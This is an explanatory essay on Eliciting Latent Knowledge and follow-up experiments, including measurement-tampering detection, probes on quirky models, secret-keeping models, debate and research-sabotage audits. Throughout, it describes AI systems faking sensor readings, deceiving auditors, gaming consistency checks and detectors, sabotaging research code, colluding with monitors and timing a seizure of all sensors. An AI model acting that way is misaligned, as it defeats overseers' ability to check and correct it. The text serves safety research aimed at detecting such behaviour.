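They also expect some errors to be harmless if the training method is biased towards the direct translator. For example, if that bias were worth four labels, training would still produce the simulator in the example with 10 errors, but would produce the direct translator if there were only three. This is why they spend most of their effort on the case with perfect labels, where the bias alone determines which one training produces.

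### The builder and the breaker

The authors test ideas with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can try to show that the breaker's world is implausible or contradicts itself. If that fails, the authors reject the method, however unlikely the breaker's world is.

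The breaker has to find a case in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that it is wrong. Swapping the diamond for a fake and taking the original counts as theft. Replacing its atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years is a borderline case, so the breaker can't win with it.

The failure stories in Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) have the same role as the breaker. The first, in which a plan fakes the camera footage, rules out the unaligned benchmark. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes much the same failure across a whole economy.

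Filling in the details can show that a failure story makes no sense. Christiano once imagined a predictor that simulates the world atom by atom, which would defeat one of his proposals. This was impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself as part of the world. He then replaced the atomic simulation with a mixture of rough high-level reasoning and a simpler model that people would find alien. The revised story made sense, so he went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

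The authors care about the worst case for two main reasons. A method that works for AI at the human level may fail soon afterwards, possibly without a clear warning and before anyone has time to develop a replacement. Researchers can also reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

A critic could object that almost any method fails in some imaginable world, so the breaker wins too easily. Christiano answers that he strongly feels people should be able to get an AI they built to do roughly what they want. He adds that theoretical problems often turn out to be either solvable or hard for identifiable reasons. He put the chance of finding a method without any plausible failure story at 25 to 50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter.

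Treating the method as a gamble seems fair. But when the breaker defeats a proposal, we learn that the proposal has no guarantee of working, and very little about how often it would fail in practice. Some experiments are encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, simple probes that read a model's internal activity usually recovered what it knew even when its answers were false.

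### Better-informed labellers

One group of proposals tries to find questions that the direct translator gets right and the human simulator gets wrong. The labels for these questions have to come from someone who knows more than the person watching the video.

The person operating the vault could do this by trying to fool the people watching. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator uses flaw 9 to hide a theft. The watchers happen to check flaws 12, 17 and 90, find nothing, and conclude that the diamond is safe. The operator knows about the theft and provides the label, so a reporter that simulates the watchers gets the question wrong.

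But training could produce a reporter that simulates a tireless watcher who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on every question a human operator can set. It fails only when the vault's AI uses an attack that no person understands, such as a pattern of memory use that looks harmless but corrupts the data through a little-known property of transistors.

AI assistants could teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues consider methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people with AI helpers break a hard question into easier ones. They assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, but find that giving people ideas they can understand may take far more computation than training a predictor. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters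 a little at a time to reduce its errors. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that could explain why each protein folds as it does.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls for a method that takes only slightly more computation than the unaligned benchmark. With much more computation, people might eventually learn everything the predictor knows. Within the tighter limit, a reporter could simulate the best-informed people the available computation allows, and the vault's AI could still know about an attack that those people have never heard of.

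The builder can also skip the teaching and search directly for the model of the world that would best help people predict the footage, an approach Christiano calls imitative generalisation. If it works as hoped, people get a model as good as the predictor's and can use it to label questions themselves. But the best model might not include the concept of a diamond. It could describe everything in terms of fields or some other unfamiliar scheme, and people using it would forecast the footage perfectly without knowing how to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

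When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as finding out how an AI's model of the world corresponds to a human's. Researchers call this problem ontology identification, and they were working on it well before 2021. ARC thought that people who had the AI's model in front of them might spot the right correspondence in a few years, even if discovering the model themselves would have taken thousands of years. But it couldn't say how they would recognise that the correspondence was right.

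### Penalties on the reporter

A second group of proposals keeps the labels unchanged and penalises reporters for how they work. The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator, at least when the predictor is small.

An invented example shows why this may not last. The simulator takes 1 million parameters, whatever the predictor's size, and the translator takes 50,000 for a small predictor. If the translator grows in proportion to the predictor, it will be as large as the simulator once the predictor is 20 times larger, and beyond that the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on how complicated translation could become.

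A penalty on computation time faces a similar objection, since looking through an enormous predictor for a diamond could take longer than imitating a person. But here the translator has a lasting advantage, because it can reuse much of the work the predictor has already done. The simulator is still faster if the reasoning it has to imitate is easy enough. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not rule out a clever set of hard training questions that would make the translator faster, and it describes this proposal as much more promising than the earlier ones.

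They also considered penalising reporters that wait for the predictor's last results. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen later rips. An honest reporter can answer once the predictor has predicted the theft. A human simulator has to wait for the end of the video, because its answer depends on whether people will see the rip.

The breaker changes the order of events. A very competent robber rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It then reports that the diamond is safe, even if the robber later takes it, which is the behaviour the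 penalty was meant to prevent.

In another proposal, the builder penalises reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator works with only one predictor and gives nonsense with any other, while a human simulator works with any predictor that produces videos. The breaker answers with a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and deliberately gives nonsense if it isn't. The check adds little to the simulator when the predictor is easy to describe, as it would be if it applied a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms.

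### Consistency checks

People could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. If tampering occurs in two nearly identical situations but is obvious in only one, and the reporter's answers mention it only there, those answers are probably what people would have concluded anyway.

In a subtler example from the report, a thief comes to the vault, which has a 1% chance of stopping the theft and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that all seems well. Sometimes the vault first reads one location in memory over and over, a step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor knows this, so when it happens, it puts the chance of tampering at 49%. People can see the strange memory use but don't know what it means, so they still put the chances of tampering and of a real defence at 1% each.

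Now the camera shows a safe diamond in about half of these cases. In each of those, a person would think tampering and a real defence equally likely, so the human simulator reports about a 25% chance of each, averaged over all the cases. It reports only a 0.5% chance of both, because either is enough to explain the picture. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% for tampering, 1% for a real defence, and about 0.5% for both, which is what unrelated events would give. People who looked at many answers could therefore notice something odd about the simulator without knowing anything about memory.

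A reporter could also learn to pass this test by working out which patterns people will look for and adjusting its answers to remove them. This mostly requires knowing how people reason, so for a large enough predictor it could still take less computation than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive and that some check might give honesty a large advantage. They doubt that consistency alone would be enough, because more than one consistent account may fit the same observations.

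"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests combining these ideas if people had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as problematic if any reporter mentions tampering. A faulty reporter is most likely to repeat what a person would believe, so people should take even one report of trouble they can't see seriously. The paper adds that this reasoning fails as soon as somebody trains reporters to give alarming answers. The watchdogs in Christiano's story fail for the same reason.

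### Why not just add sensors?

A simpler answer to the SmartVault problem is to install more cameras, have them watch each other, and send somebody in to look. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favors having many independent sensors but gives two reasons not to rely on them. Sensors may stop working against a sophisticated enough system, and nobody can know in advance whether they will. It also seems dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

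"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" counts a person who visits the vault and writes a report as another sensor. In its most worrying case, the vault's AI, probably acting with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitors and writes the report for them. Christiano's story describes the same kind of seizure on a larger scale.

These are good reasons to want something better, but they don't show that sensors would fail in practice. In the story, sensors keep the machines honest for years. They would also help solve ELK, because reporters need training questions that people have answered correctly. In the example with 10,000 questions, if a second camera failed as rarely as the first, and for unrelated reasons, both would mislead the labeller on about one question in a million. The expected number of wrong labels would fall from 10 to 0.01. So people could use good sensors early on to train the reporters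 they will need once the sensors stop being reliable.

Christiano and colleagues say that the optimists they have talked to usually expect either that ELK will be easy in practice, even for very intelligent systems, or that people will need only weaker AI, which they can still supervise, until it has helped find a more stable solution. The researchers had met nobody who thought the problem would be real and never be solved, but wouldn't matter.

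### Narrow elicitation

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concentrates on narrow elicitation, which means getting an AI to give honest answers to questions that already make sense to people and have a clear answer. The AI wouldn't have to tell people everything it knows, explain an alien theory of physics or say whether a future is good.

Their examples are possible explanations for why people on camera look safe. In the ordinary explanation, the AI met people's needs, they went on living, and a working camera recorded them. But the data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The figures could be machines that look like people, or actors, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Narrow elicitation only has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others, which the AI could describe as chance or as something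 beyond people's understanding.

In one case, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7. If tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards 7, the AI may call the choice random, because people had no better explanation anyway. But if Alice asks him for the capital of France and a machine in his hollowed-out brain produces the word "Paris", it would be plainly wrong for the AI to say that he learned the answer at school.

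Narrow elicitation might be enough because people can put off the harder questions. As long as AI keeps them safe and leaves them free to think, their wiser future selves can decide what they want from the far future. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a chain of decisions. A person uses the AI's honest answers to compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow, and chooses the one they would most trust to decide next. A version that had a meal would usually be better than one that missed it. The chosen person does the same for the following day, and after many steps someone may understand enough to judge the long-term outcome. The AI doesn't have to know what this person will want, beyond the fairly safe guess that they won't want to be powerless.

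Someone could interfere with this chain without doing anything that looks wrong. In one example, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Narrow elicitation wouldn't flag this, because the person has eaten and slept and sees nothing wrong with how they changed their mind. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes comparing this person with versions who saw other advertisements, nearly all of whom would think a world of paperclips is rather bad. The paper says this approach needs much more work, partly because the AI would have to answer questions about worlds that never happen.

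This gap is close to Wei Dai's worry that persuasive AI could damage people's judgment. An honest reporter could confirm that the cameras work and everyone is alive, even if people were reasoning their way to conclusions that someone else had chosen for them.

### The contest and ARC's later work

ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC ran a contest for new proposals in 2022, but it didn't produce a solution that holds up in the worst case.

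Christiano and his coauthors were most excited by the idea of examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. A direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the parts of the predictor that represent the two facts are strongly connected. A human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for an account that people would find consistent. If researchers could trace such reasons through a network, they could prefer the reporter whose consistency comes from the predictor. Christiano and his coauthors admitted that they couldn't yet say what a reason was.

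ARC's later theoretical work pursued explanations of this kind and ran into a further problem, low probability estimation, which is the subtitle of David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). The task is to estimate how likely a model is to do something very rare. Testing doesn't help much. If a system misbehaves once in a billion decisions, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. The machines in Christiano's story behave well for years and seize the sensors once, so people would want an estimate that doesn't depend on having seen a seizure.

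### Whether a solution would have changed the ending

People in the story already reject any plan whose forecast shows a visible disaster. With an honest reporter, they could also reject plans whose forecast looks fine for the wrong reason. If a system proposed a new camera network with hidden flaws, people could ask whether the cameras would still show what was in front of them in five years. If the answer was no, they could pick another plan and carry on with the boom. They wouldn't need to halt the economy or fall behind a rival, because a solution to ELK has to be nearly as efficient as the unaligned benchmark.

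It would also make warnings useful again. People couldn't check an honest reporter's warnings, just as they can't check the watchdogs in the story. But they could trust those warnings if they had good grounds to think that the training method produces honest reporters. Researchers could have established that years earlier, while people still understood the economy.

Getting an AI to pursue good plans takes more than rejecting bad ones. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this problem with Cakey, an AI that bakes cakes for a score out of 10 and eventually launches a coup to force everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. They hoped to extract the skills and knowledge that make Cakey effective, use ELK to translate its model of the world into human terms, and have people with AI assistance score predicted futures. A new system would then train on those scores. Each step has its own problems,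 but they believed that ELK contained much of the difficulty.

Even a perfect version of this plan could end in deceptive alignment, where a system with some other goal behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Christiano and his colleagues expected the techniques that solve ELK to help, since both problems require a way to favour an honest system over a dishonest one that scores just as well. But they had very little idea how hard it would be to get knowledge out of a predictor that contains its own learning or planning process. Christiano left deceptive alignment out of his story, so solving ELK would probably help more there than in a world that also had that problem.

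The remaining weakness is that not everyone has to use the reporters. A foreign army or a criminal group could run machines without them, and those machines could still attack the sensors. Honest answers would help only if people's own systems were capable enough to predict the attack, at least in outline. If they were, the plot would be hard to keep secret, because any system that predicted the seizure and had an honest reporter would reveal it when asked.

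## Experiments on finding what the measurements hide

The SmartVault began as a thought experiment, but researchers can build small versions of it and check whether a model's internal state reveals a theft that no sensor shows. Redwood Research built the closest copy, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). It consists of four text datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. In some examples, every measurement is positive although the outcome never happened. A detector has to find those examples without being told during training which ones they are.

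### A vault made of code

In the collection modelled on the SmartVault, each example is a short Python program. The vault is a list that starts with one object, a diamond. A protector and then a robber run a few lines of code, and the program then prints three measurements: the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness, and a description of the contents. A shine of 5, a hardness of 5 and the word "Diamond" in the description all indicate that the diamond is safe.

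In one program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes the glass. All three measurements are positive and the diamond is still there, so Roger and colleagues call this a real positive. In another program, the protector puts in a rock as hard as a diamond, then rewrites the vault's code so that it always gives a shine of 5 and prints the word "Diamond". The robber takes the diamond. The measurements are positive again, but the vault holds only a rock, so this is a fake positive.

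The researchers wrote 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones for such actions. The easy ones never produce a fake positive. A detector trains on 5,000 trusted examples that use only easy templates, so their measurements are always right. It also gets 20,000 untrusted examples that use both kinds of template, without the truth about the diamond. The untrusted set has 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones, so a fifth of its positives are fake. All three measurements are negative in another 7,000 examples, and they disagree in the remaining 3,000. People in Christiano's story are in a similar position, because they can vouch for the simple plans of the early years but have only the sensor readings to judge later ones.

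The other three collections replace the diamond with different outcomes. For one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. It then predicted what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank and in the transaction records. In one story, the AI copies the bank's website, emails the auditor the copy's address and prepares voices for customers who don't exist. The factory in Christiano's story deceives its owners in a similar way. GPT-4 also decided whether the money was really there, so a detector scores well on this collection by agreeing with GPT-4's judgment of each story.

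Another collection contains computer programs with 5 to 10 tests each. A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. In the last collection, a model edits a text whenever the text meets certain conditions. The detector has to determine whether the text met one particular condition, although edits for other conditions can leave the same signs. The researchers call this setup very artificial.

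### Learning from failed tampering

Roger and colleagues train a small language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. This model corresponds to the predictor in ELK. To predict that a program will print "Diamond" after the robber has left with the diamond, the model probably has to keep track of what happened to the diamond and to the vault's code. Most of the detectors are linear probes, which multiply each number in the model's internal state by a weight and add up the results.

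A probe trained only on the trusted examples can go wrong in the way ARC described. In those examples, "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements are positive" are always either both true or both false, so without further information the probe may learn to detect either one.

The method that did best on most of the collections gets this clue from failed tampering. If the shine and hardness are right but the description doesn't mention a diamond, something has interfered with the vault. The researchers therefore train a probe to separate examples whose measurements disagree from trusted examples, where they know nothing interfered. They then apply the probe to examples whose measurements are all positive, hoping it will also detect tampering that fully succeeded.

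There is good reason to expect this to work. Suppose two cameras watch a diamond, and a thief tries to fake both pictures but manages only one. The pictures then contradict each other, which would hardly ever happen if nobody had tried to fake anything. If an honest guard fails to protect the diamond, both cameras show an empty pedestal. So failed tampering looks different from failed honest work, and a model that predicts the footage may represent the attempt to tamper in the same way whether or not it succeeds.

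The researchers also tried other clues:

- A "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake positives are the stranger of the untrusted ones.
- Concept erasure removes from the internal state the direction that encodes "all the measurements are positive", and then trains a probe on the trusted examples with whatever is left.
- Exclusion fine-tuning leaves the untrusted positives out of part of the training, so that the model's overall verdict might come to depend on the diamond and ignore signs of tampering.

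Asking a strong chatbot whether the diamond is there would work on some of these collections, and the researchers got the true answers for the stories that way. They don't expect it to work in the cases that matter most. A chatbot is trained on a great deal of text about what people believed, and on none in which the right answer required superhuman understanding, so in a hard case it would probably answer as a person would.

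### How well the detectors did

Roger and colleagues score a detector by the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. To estimate the best score a detector could achieve, they also train a probe on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

| Collection | Result |
|---|---|
| Vault | Four methods beat the simple baselines. The probe for failed tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. |
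| Profit stories | The probe for failed tampering did best but fell far short of the upper bound, which was close to perfect. |
| Edited texts | The same probe beat the simple baselines but stayed well below the upper bound. |
| Program tests | No method clearly beat the simplest baselines. |

The paper is inconsistent about how close the four methods come to the upper bound on the vault task. According to its results section, none comes close, but according to its summary table, all four do. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the accompanying blog post, is more cautious, saying that no current method reliably matches training on the true answers.

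On the profit stories, some simple baselines scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate forged profits as more genuine than real ones. The failure on program tests is harder to interpret. The function that doubles its first number passes its tests by luck, and nobody tried to interfere with the tests, so there is no failed tampering to learn from. The model also struggled to tell correct functions from wrong ones even when it trained on the true answers.

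To choose a cut-off for the vault, the researchers treated the detector's scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for real positives and one for fakes, and aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. The probe for failed tampering let through 3.8%, which would be 76 of the 2,000 fakes. Assuming for simplicity that the two curves are equally wide, I estimate from the probe's overall score of 0.93 that this cut-off also rejects about 38% of the real positives. That would leave roughly 5,000 real positives and 76 fakes, reducing the share of fakes from 20% to about 1.5%.

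This detector would change the incentives of the investment adviser from the earlier example, whose honest fund earned 7 and whose undiscovered fraud earned 20. Suppose the adviser is rewarded only if its plan passes the detector. Honest work then earns 0.62 × 7, or about 4.3 on average, and a fraud that no auditor could ever discover earns 0.038 × 20, or about 0.8. No penalty on discovered fraud could deter such a fraud, but even a mediocre detector could, because it reads the model's internal state and can catch fraud that leaves no other evidence.

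The calculation assumes that each fraud has the same small chance of getting through. Instead, the detector might always catch 962 of 1,000 kinds of fraud and always miss the other 38. Each of those 38 would still earn 20, and training would steer the adviser towards them. Roger and colleagues worked with fixed examples and didn't train any system to evade their detectors, so their scores don't show how quickly this would happen.

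### Why the seizure would be harder to catch

In one variant of the profit stories, the researchers added a passage stating whether the audit would turn up contradictions or signs of tampering. The probe for failed tampering stopped working, probably because it had learned to predict whether an auditor would find evidence rather than whether any tampering had occurred. The human simulator makes much the same mistake. Training the whole model from scratch on the same signal worked much better, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95.

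The researchers consider this variant quite unrealistic, since real plans don't include a statement of what the auditors will find. But the AI systems in Christiano's story train on what auditors find, so whether an auditor will notice is one of the most useful things for them to predict. They seem likely to represent that prediction clearly, and a probe could pick it up by mistake.

The method also needs examples of failed tampering. In the seizure described earlier, a system did honest work until its chance of success passed 95%, or 99.5% if the penalty for failure was large. Systems like that would leave very few failed attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggest that people write their own examples of partial tampering, which should be feasible even if people couldn't fake every measurement at once. They also suggest training a copy of the model to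 tamper in an environment where it can't do much harm.

If a criminal group attacks a camera and the vault's AI successfully defends it, the probe may also respond much as it would to successful tampering, because either could easily have failed and left evidence. The people in the story would need to tell the two cases apart, since their own machines spend a lot of effort protecting cameras from other people's drones.

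Redwood's work mainly targets failures that people can survive a few times. An AI that buys electricity and pretends its power plant generated it does limited damage before somebody trains the behaviour away. When a reader of the blog post asked what would happen if the AI took over the world to protect its power plant from being shut down, Roger and his co-authors replied that a takeover through many small actions should have effects that people could measure along the way, but that an escape in just a few actions was a separate and more serious kind of failure.

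For those serious cases, the paper suggests that people could use the AI's own predictions of the measurements to check a plan before anyone carries it out. This resembles the forecasts in Christiano's story, with a tampering detector added. The paper warns that the system predicting the measurements might collude with the one proposing the plans, and then the detector would fail when it is most needed.

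The authors had claimed that detecting tampering would be enough wherever people can build robust and redundant measurements. A later reviewer on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, doubted that people could do this for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. Such measurements exist for a diamond, and probably for a power plant, but it is much less clear what the independent measurements would be for advice on how to run a ministry. The reviewer also found the definition of measurement tampering slippery and was disappointed that almost nobody had used the benchmark, though he still thought it a useful testbed.

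### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who isn't

Any detector of this kind works only if the truth can still be read from inside a model that gives false answers. Alex Mallen and others tested this in 2023 in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 kinds of question, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the question mentions Alice and to make a particular mistake when it mentions Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78, and thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

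The hardest test imitates the situation of people overseeing a more capable AI. The researchers train a probe only on Alice's easiest questions, whose answers people could check, and then use it on Bob's hardest ones. During training, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so again the probe could learn to detect either.

The best probe mostly learned the truth. A probe that follows Bob's answers scores 0.53 on his hardest questions, and a probe with access to the true answers scores 0.87 on Alice's. The best probe scored 0.79, so the share of the gap it recovered was

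$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.76$$

which the paper gives as 75% from unrounded figures. When the researchers tested the step from Alice to Bob without also making the questions harder, the best probe recovered 89%.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and probes recovered the truth most easily from the middle ones. Probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say instead. Mallen and his co-authors therefore choose the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at the best layer, tested on questions like those it was trained on. People can use this rule without knowing any of the answers they are trying to find.

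Other results were more mixed. One method searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, so it needs almost no labels. That would be attractive if people's labels were unreliable. It recovered 54% of the gap, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on every question, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabelled questions. In the one model tested with more varied wording, average recovery across all the methods fell from 63% to 41%, but rose back to 61% when the researchers put the varied text inside a standard question. More capable models had more recoverable knowledge, at least within this range of sizes.

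### Flagging unusual thinking

The same work also tried a detector that doesn't ask what is true. It records what the probes at every layer give for Alice's easy questions, and works out the average $\mu$ and the typical pattern of variation $\Sigma$. For a new question with probe readings $x$, it calculates the distance

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

With only one probe, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. A large distance suggests that the model is reaching its answer in an unusual way. The detector is given no examples of Bob, but it distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It was close to perfect on most of the arithmetic, and worse on questions where fine-tuning had barely taught the model Bob's mistakes.

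People in Christiano's story could use an alarm like this even if they didn't understand the plan that set it off. It would need a reference set from a time when they trusted the machines, and the early factories could serve as one because people could check those themselves. But honest plans also change over time. Alice's hard questions differ from her easy ones only in difficulty, whereas a factory designed after several years of runaway growth might differ from the early ones in almost every respect, and an alarm that goes off for everything new is no better than the watchdogs who flag every charge.

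A probe that is less accurate than people would still be useful if it made different mistakes. If auditors miss 5% of frauds and a probe misses 25%, and the two fail for unrelated reasons, only about 1.25% of frauds get past both. Adding an independent camera helps in the same way, but a probe may be more independent of the existing cameras than another camera would be.

The main weakness of the experiment is that training did not reward the models for hiding anything. The researchers taught them Bob's mistakes directly, and the mistakes follow simple rules that the models learned alongside the correct answers. A model that was rewarded for fooling people, and sometimes lost the reward when a probe exposed it, might learn to store the correct answers differently.

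### Models with secrets

Later experiments moved from wrong answers to information that a model withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of the party game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word never appears in the training data or the prompt, so the model must have worked it out. The secret word is therefore a fairly good example of latent knowledge, and it is much easier to check than knowledge of a plot involving factories.

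Cywiński and colleagues tried to find the hidden word both by questioning the model and by looking inside it. They used the logit lens, which treats the state of a middle layer as if it were the last and shows which words are most likely at that point. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the internal state down into a small number of active features that researchers can often interpret. Both approaches worked in this simple setting. They describe the work as a proof of concept and call for tests on more complex models.

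In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers also trained models to keep secrets, and compared methods that need access to a model's internals with methods that use only its text. The difference matters because outside auditors generally get only text access to a model before its release. One text method has the model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to keep a secret in its own replies may be more likely to reveal it when writing as the user.

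Some researchers now train something very close to ELK's reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret a model's internal state. It instead trains an additional persona inside the model, so that the persona can draw directly on the model's knowledge. In support, it cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can.

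Putting the reporter inside the model should give it better access to what the model knows, but people can train it only on questions they can check, so it could still become a human simulator. A persona that shares most of the model's machinery might also share any tendency the model has learned to hide information.

Roger, Mallen, Cywiński and their colleagues deliberately created the tampering, mistakes or secrets they studied. None of them studied a model that had learned to tamper because tampering scored well, as happens in Christiano's story. Roger and colleagues describe their datasets as toy versions of measurement tampering. They wanted later work to train a model that has an incentive to tamper, partly because the model would then have to understand the trick well enough to carry it out. Some models now cheat on their tests without being taught to, so this experiment has become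 much easier to run.

### Debate between AI systems

People who can't read a machine's internal state could have other machines argue about its plans. Christiano proposed this method, called debate, with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei in 2018, and Wei Dai later asked him why the safety researchers in the story don't use it. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who won. The judge may not be able to follow a thousand-step plan, but can perhaps check the one step that the opposing debater attacks. If false claims are harder to defend than true ones, training the systems to win should make them honest.

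Christiano replied that such methods, or better ones, had already produced the story's machines. That doesn't explain why the methods fail, but his answer about inspectors suggests a reason. Debate works by pointing out flaws, so it can't help against a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after its flaws are pointed out. One debater might correctly claim that ten thousand cameras will fail together because of how their chips interact, but if the other denied it, the judge would have no step simple enough to check.

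It therefore matters how often real plans are like that. Debaters could sometimes avoid the problem by demonstrating a flaw, as an inspector could by faking one camera's picture on request. A demonstration would expose a flaw that can be triggered early, but not one that depends on all the cameras running at once.

Early experiments on debate and AI assistance were encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* cites Julian Michael and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that debate helps people supervise unreliable experts, and Akbir Khan and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that debating with more persuasive models leads to more truthful answers. The second finding suggests that, on the questions tested, persuasive skill helped the honest side more. This is relevant to the story because more persuasive debaters might also be expected to mislead judges more often.

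Experiments like these need somebody who knows the right answer. Samuel Bowman and colleagues built on an approach called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses a model that knows more than its supervisors but less than a group of experts. The supervisors try to get correct answers out of the model, and the experts then grade the results. This is a sensible way to measure progress now, but it can only cover questions that some human can answer. By the later part of Christiano's story, no human experts know more than the AI systems.

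### Letting AI do the alignment research

Christiano hoped that AI assistants would have time to do much of the alignment work, and he told a commenter that if machines couldn't solve the problem in the time available, people probably couldn't have solved it in advance. This approach depends heavily on whether the assistants do good research and whether people can tell if it is good.

Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* tested whether auditors can detect sabotage in machine learning research code. In the paper's examples, a misaligned assistant might work sloppily to slow the research down, make AI systems look safer than they are, or train its successor to be misaligned. The test uses nine research projects, each with sabotaged versions of its code. Neither leading AI models nor people working with them could reliably tell which versions had been sabotaged. The best auditor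 was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

That is a worse result for AI critics than the debate experiments, and it concerns the kind of work people would most want critics to check. An unreliable auditor can still be useful against an assistant that sabotages repeatedly. If the auditor has an independent 20% chance of catching each sabotaged project, it has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. This helps only if people can confirm the sabotage, because if the auditor also flags 20% of honest projects, its flags alone don't help distinguish them from sabotaged ones.

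People can often catch hidden flaws in research code by rerunning it. If an AI assistant has tested a tampering detector on the detector's own training data without saying so, somebody can fix that line and rerun the experiment, and the score will drop. The people in Christiano's story who take apart a factory full of unfamiliar components have nothing comparable to rerun. This is a reason to think AI systems could safely do a good deal of alignment research while experiments remain small enough to repeat.

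An assistant whose only goal is to make its research look good could do this less obviously than by sabotage, by producing a tampering detector that works only on the kinds of tampering people know how to test for. Christiano made the same point about security cameras. The vault results are somewhat reassuring, since the researchers left a quarter of the hard actions out of training in each version of the dataset, and the detectors did about as well on programs that used those actions. But the same people had written all the actions in the same style, so the ones left out still resembled the ones used in training.

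Rerunning an experiment doesn't help check research whose result is an argument, such as a case that some training method will stay safe at a scale nobody has tried. People would have to judge the argument, probably with AI advisers on both sides, and they could miss the kind of subtle mistake that worried Dai.

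## Real models that cheat their own tests

Christiano's story assumes that systems trained to produce good-looking results come to aim for them. Its ending depends on this assumption, because only a system that aims to make the whole record look good has to seize every camera at once. Models that learn to cheat during ordinary training are better evidence of which goals training produces than the planted tampering in the vault.

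### Three goals that fit the same training

Suppose a warehouse system is rewarded according to inspectors' ratings. It may come to want to satisfy the inspectors and anyone who later audits them, as in Christiano's story. It may care only about the ratings given to the copy of itself in training. Or it may want something unrelated, such as more warehouses, and please the inspectors because developers replace systems that do badly. The system does the same work during training in each case, but Christiano expected the failures to look different.

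| What the system cares about | What it has to control | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Results that look good to people, even after audits | All the sensors, and everyone who could correct the record | Years of good behaviour, then a seizure of everything at once |
| The data that reaches its own copy | The computers it runs on | Usually somewhat earlier, while cameras elsewhere may still work |
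| Something unrelated | Enough resources that people can't take them back | Usually somewhat earlier, perhaps in full view of the cameras |

In the earlier example, honest work earned the system 95 of a possible 100 points, so it had no reason to seize the sensors until its chance of success passed 95%. A system pursuing something people would never give it might get only 2 points by behaving well, so a 2% chance of success would be enough to justify an attempt. It may still wait for better odds. If its chance is 10% this year and 40% next year, waiting is better as long as it has more than a one in four chance of still being in use by then. If developers replace their models often, such a system has less reason to wait, and they are more likely to see a clumsy attempt early on.

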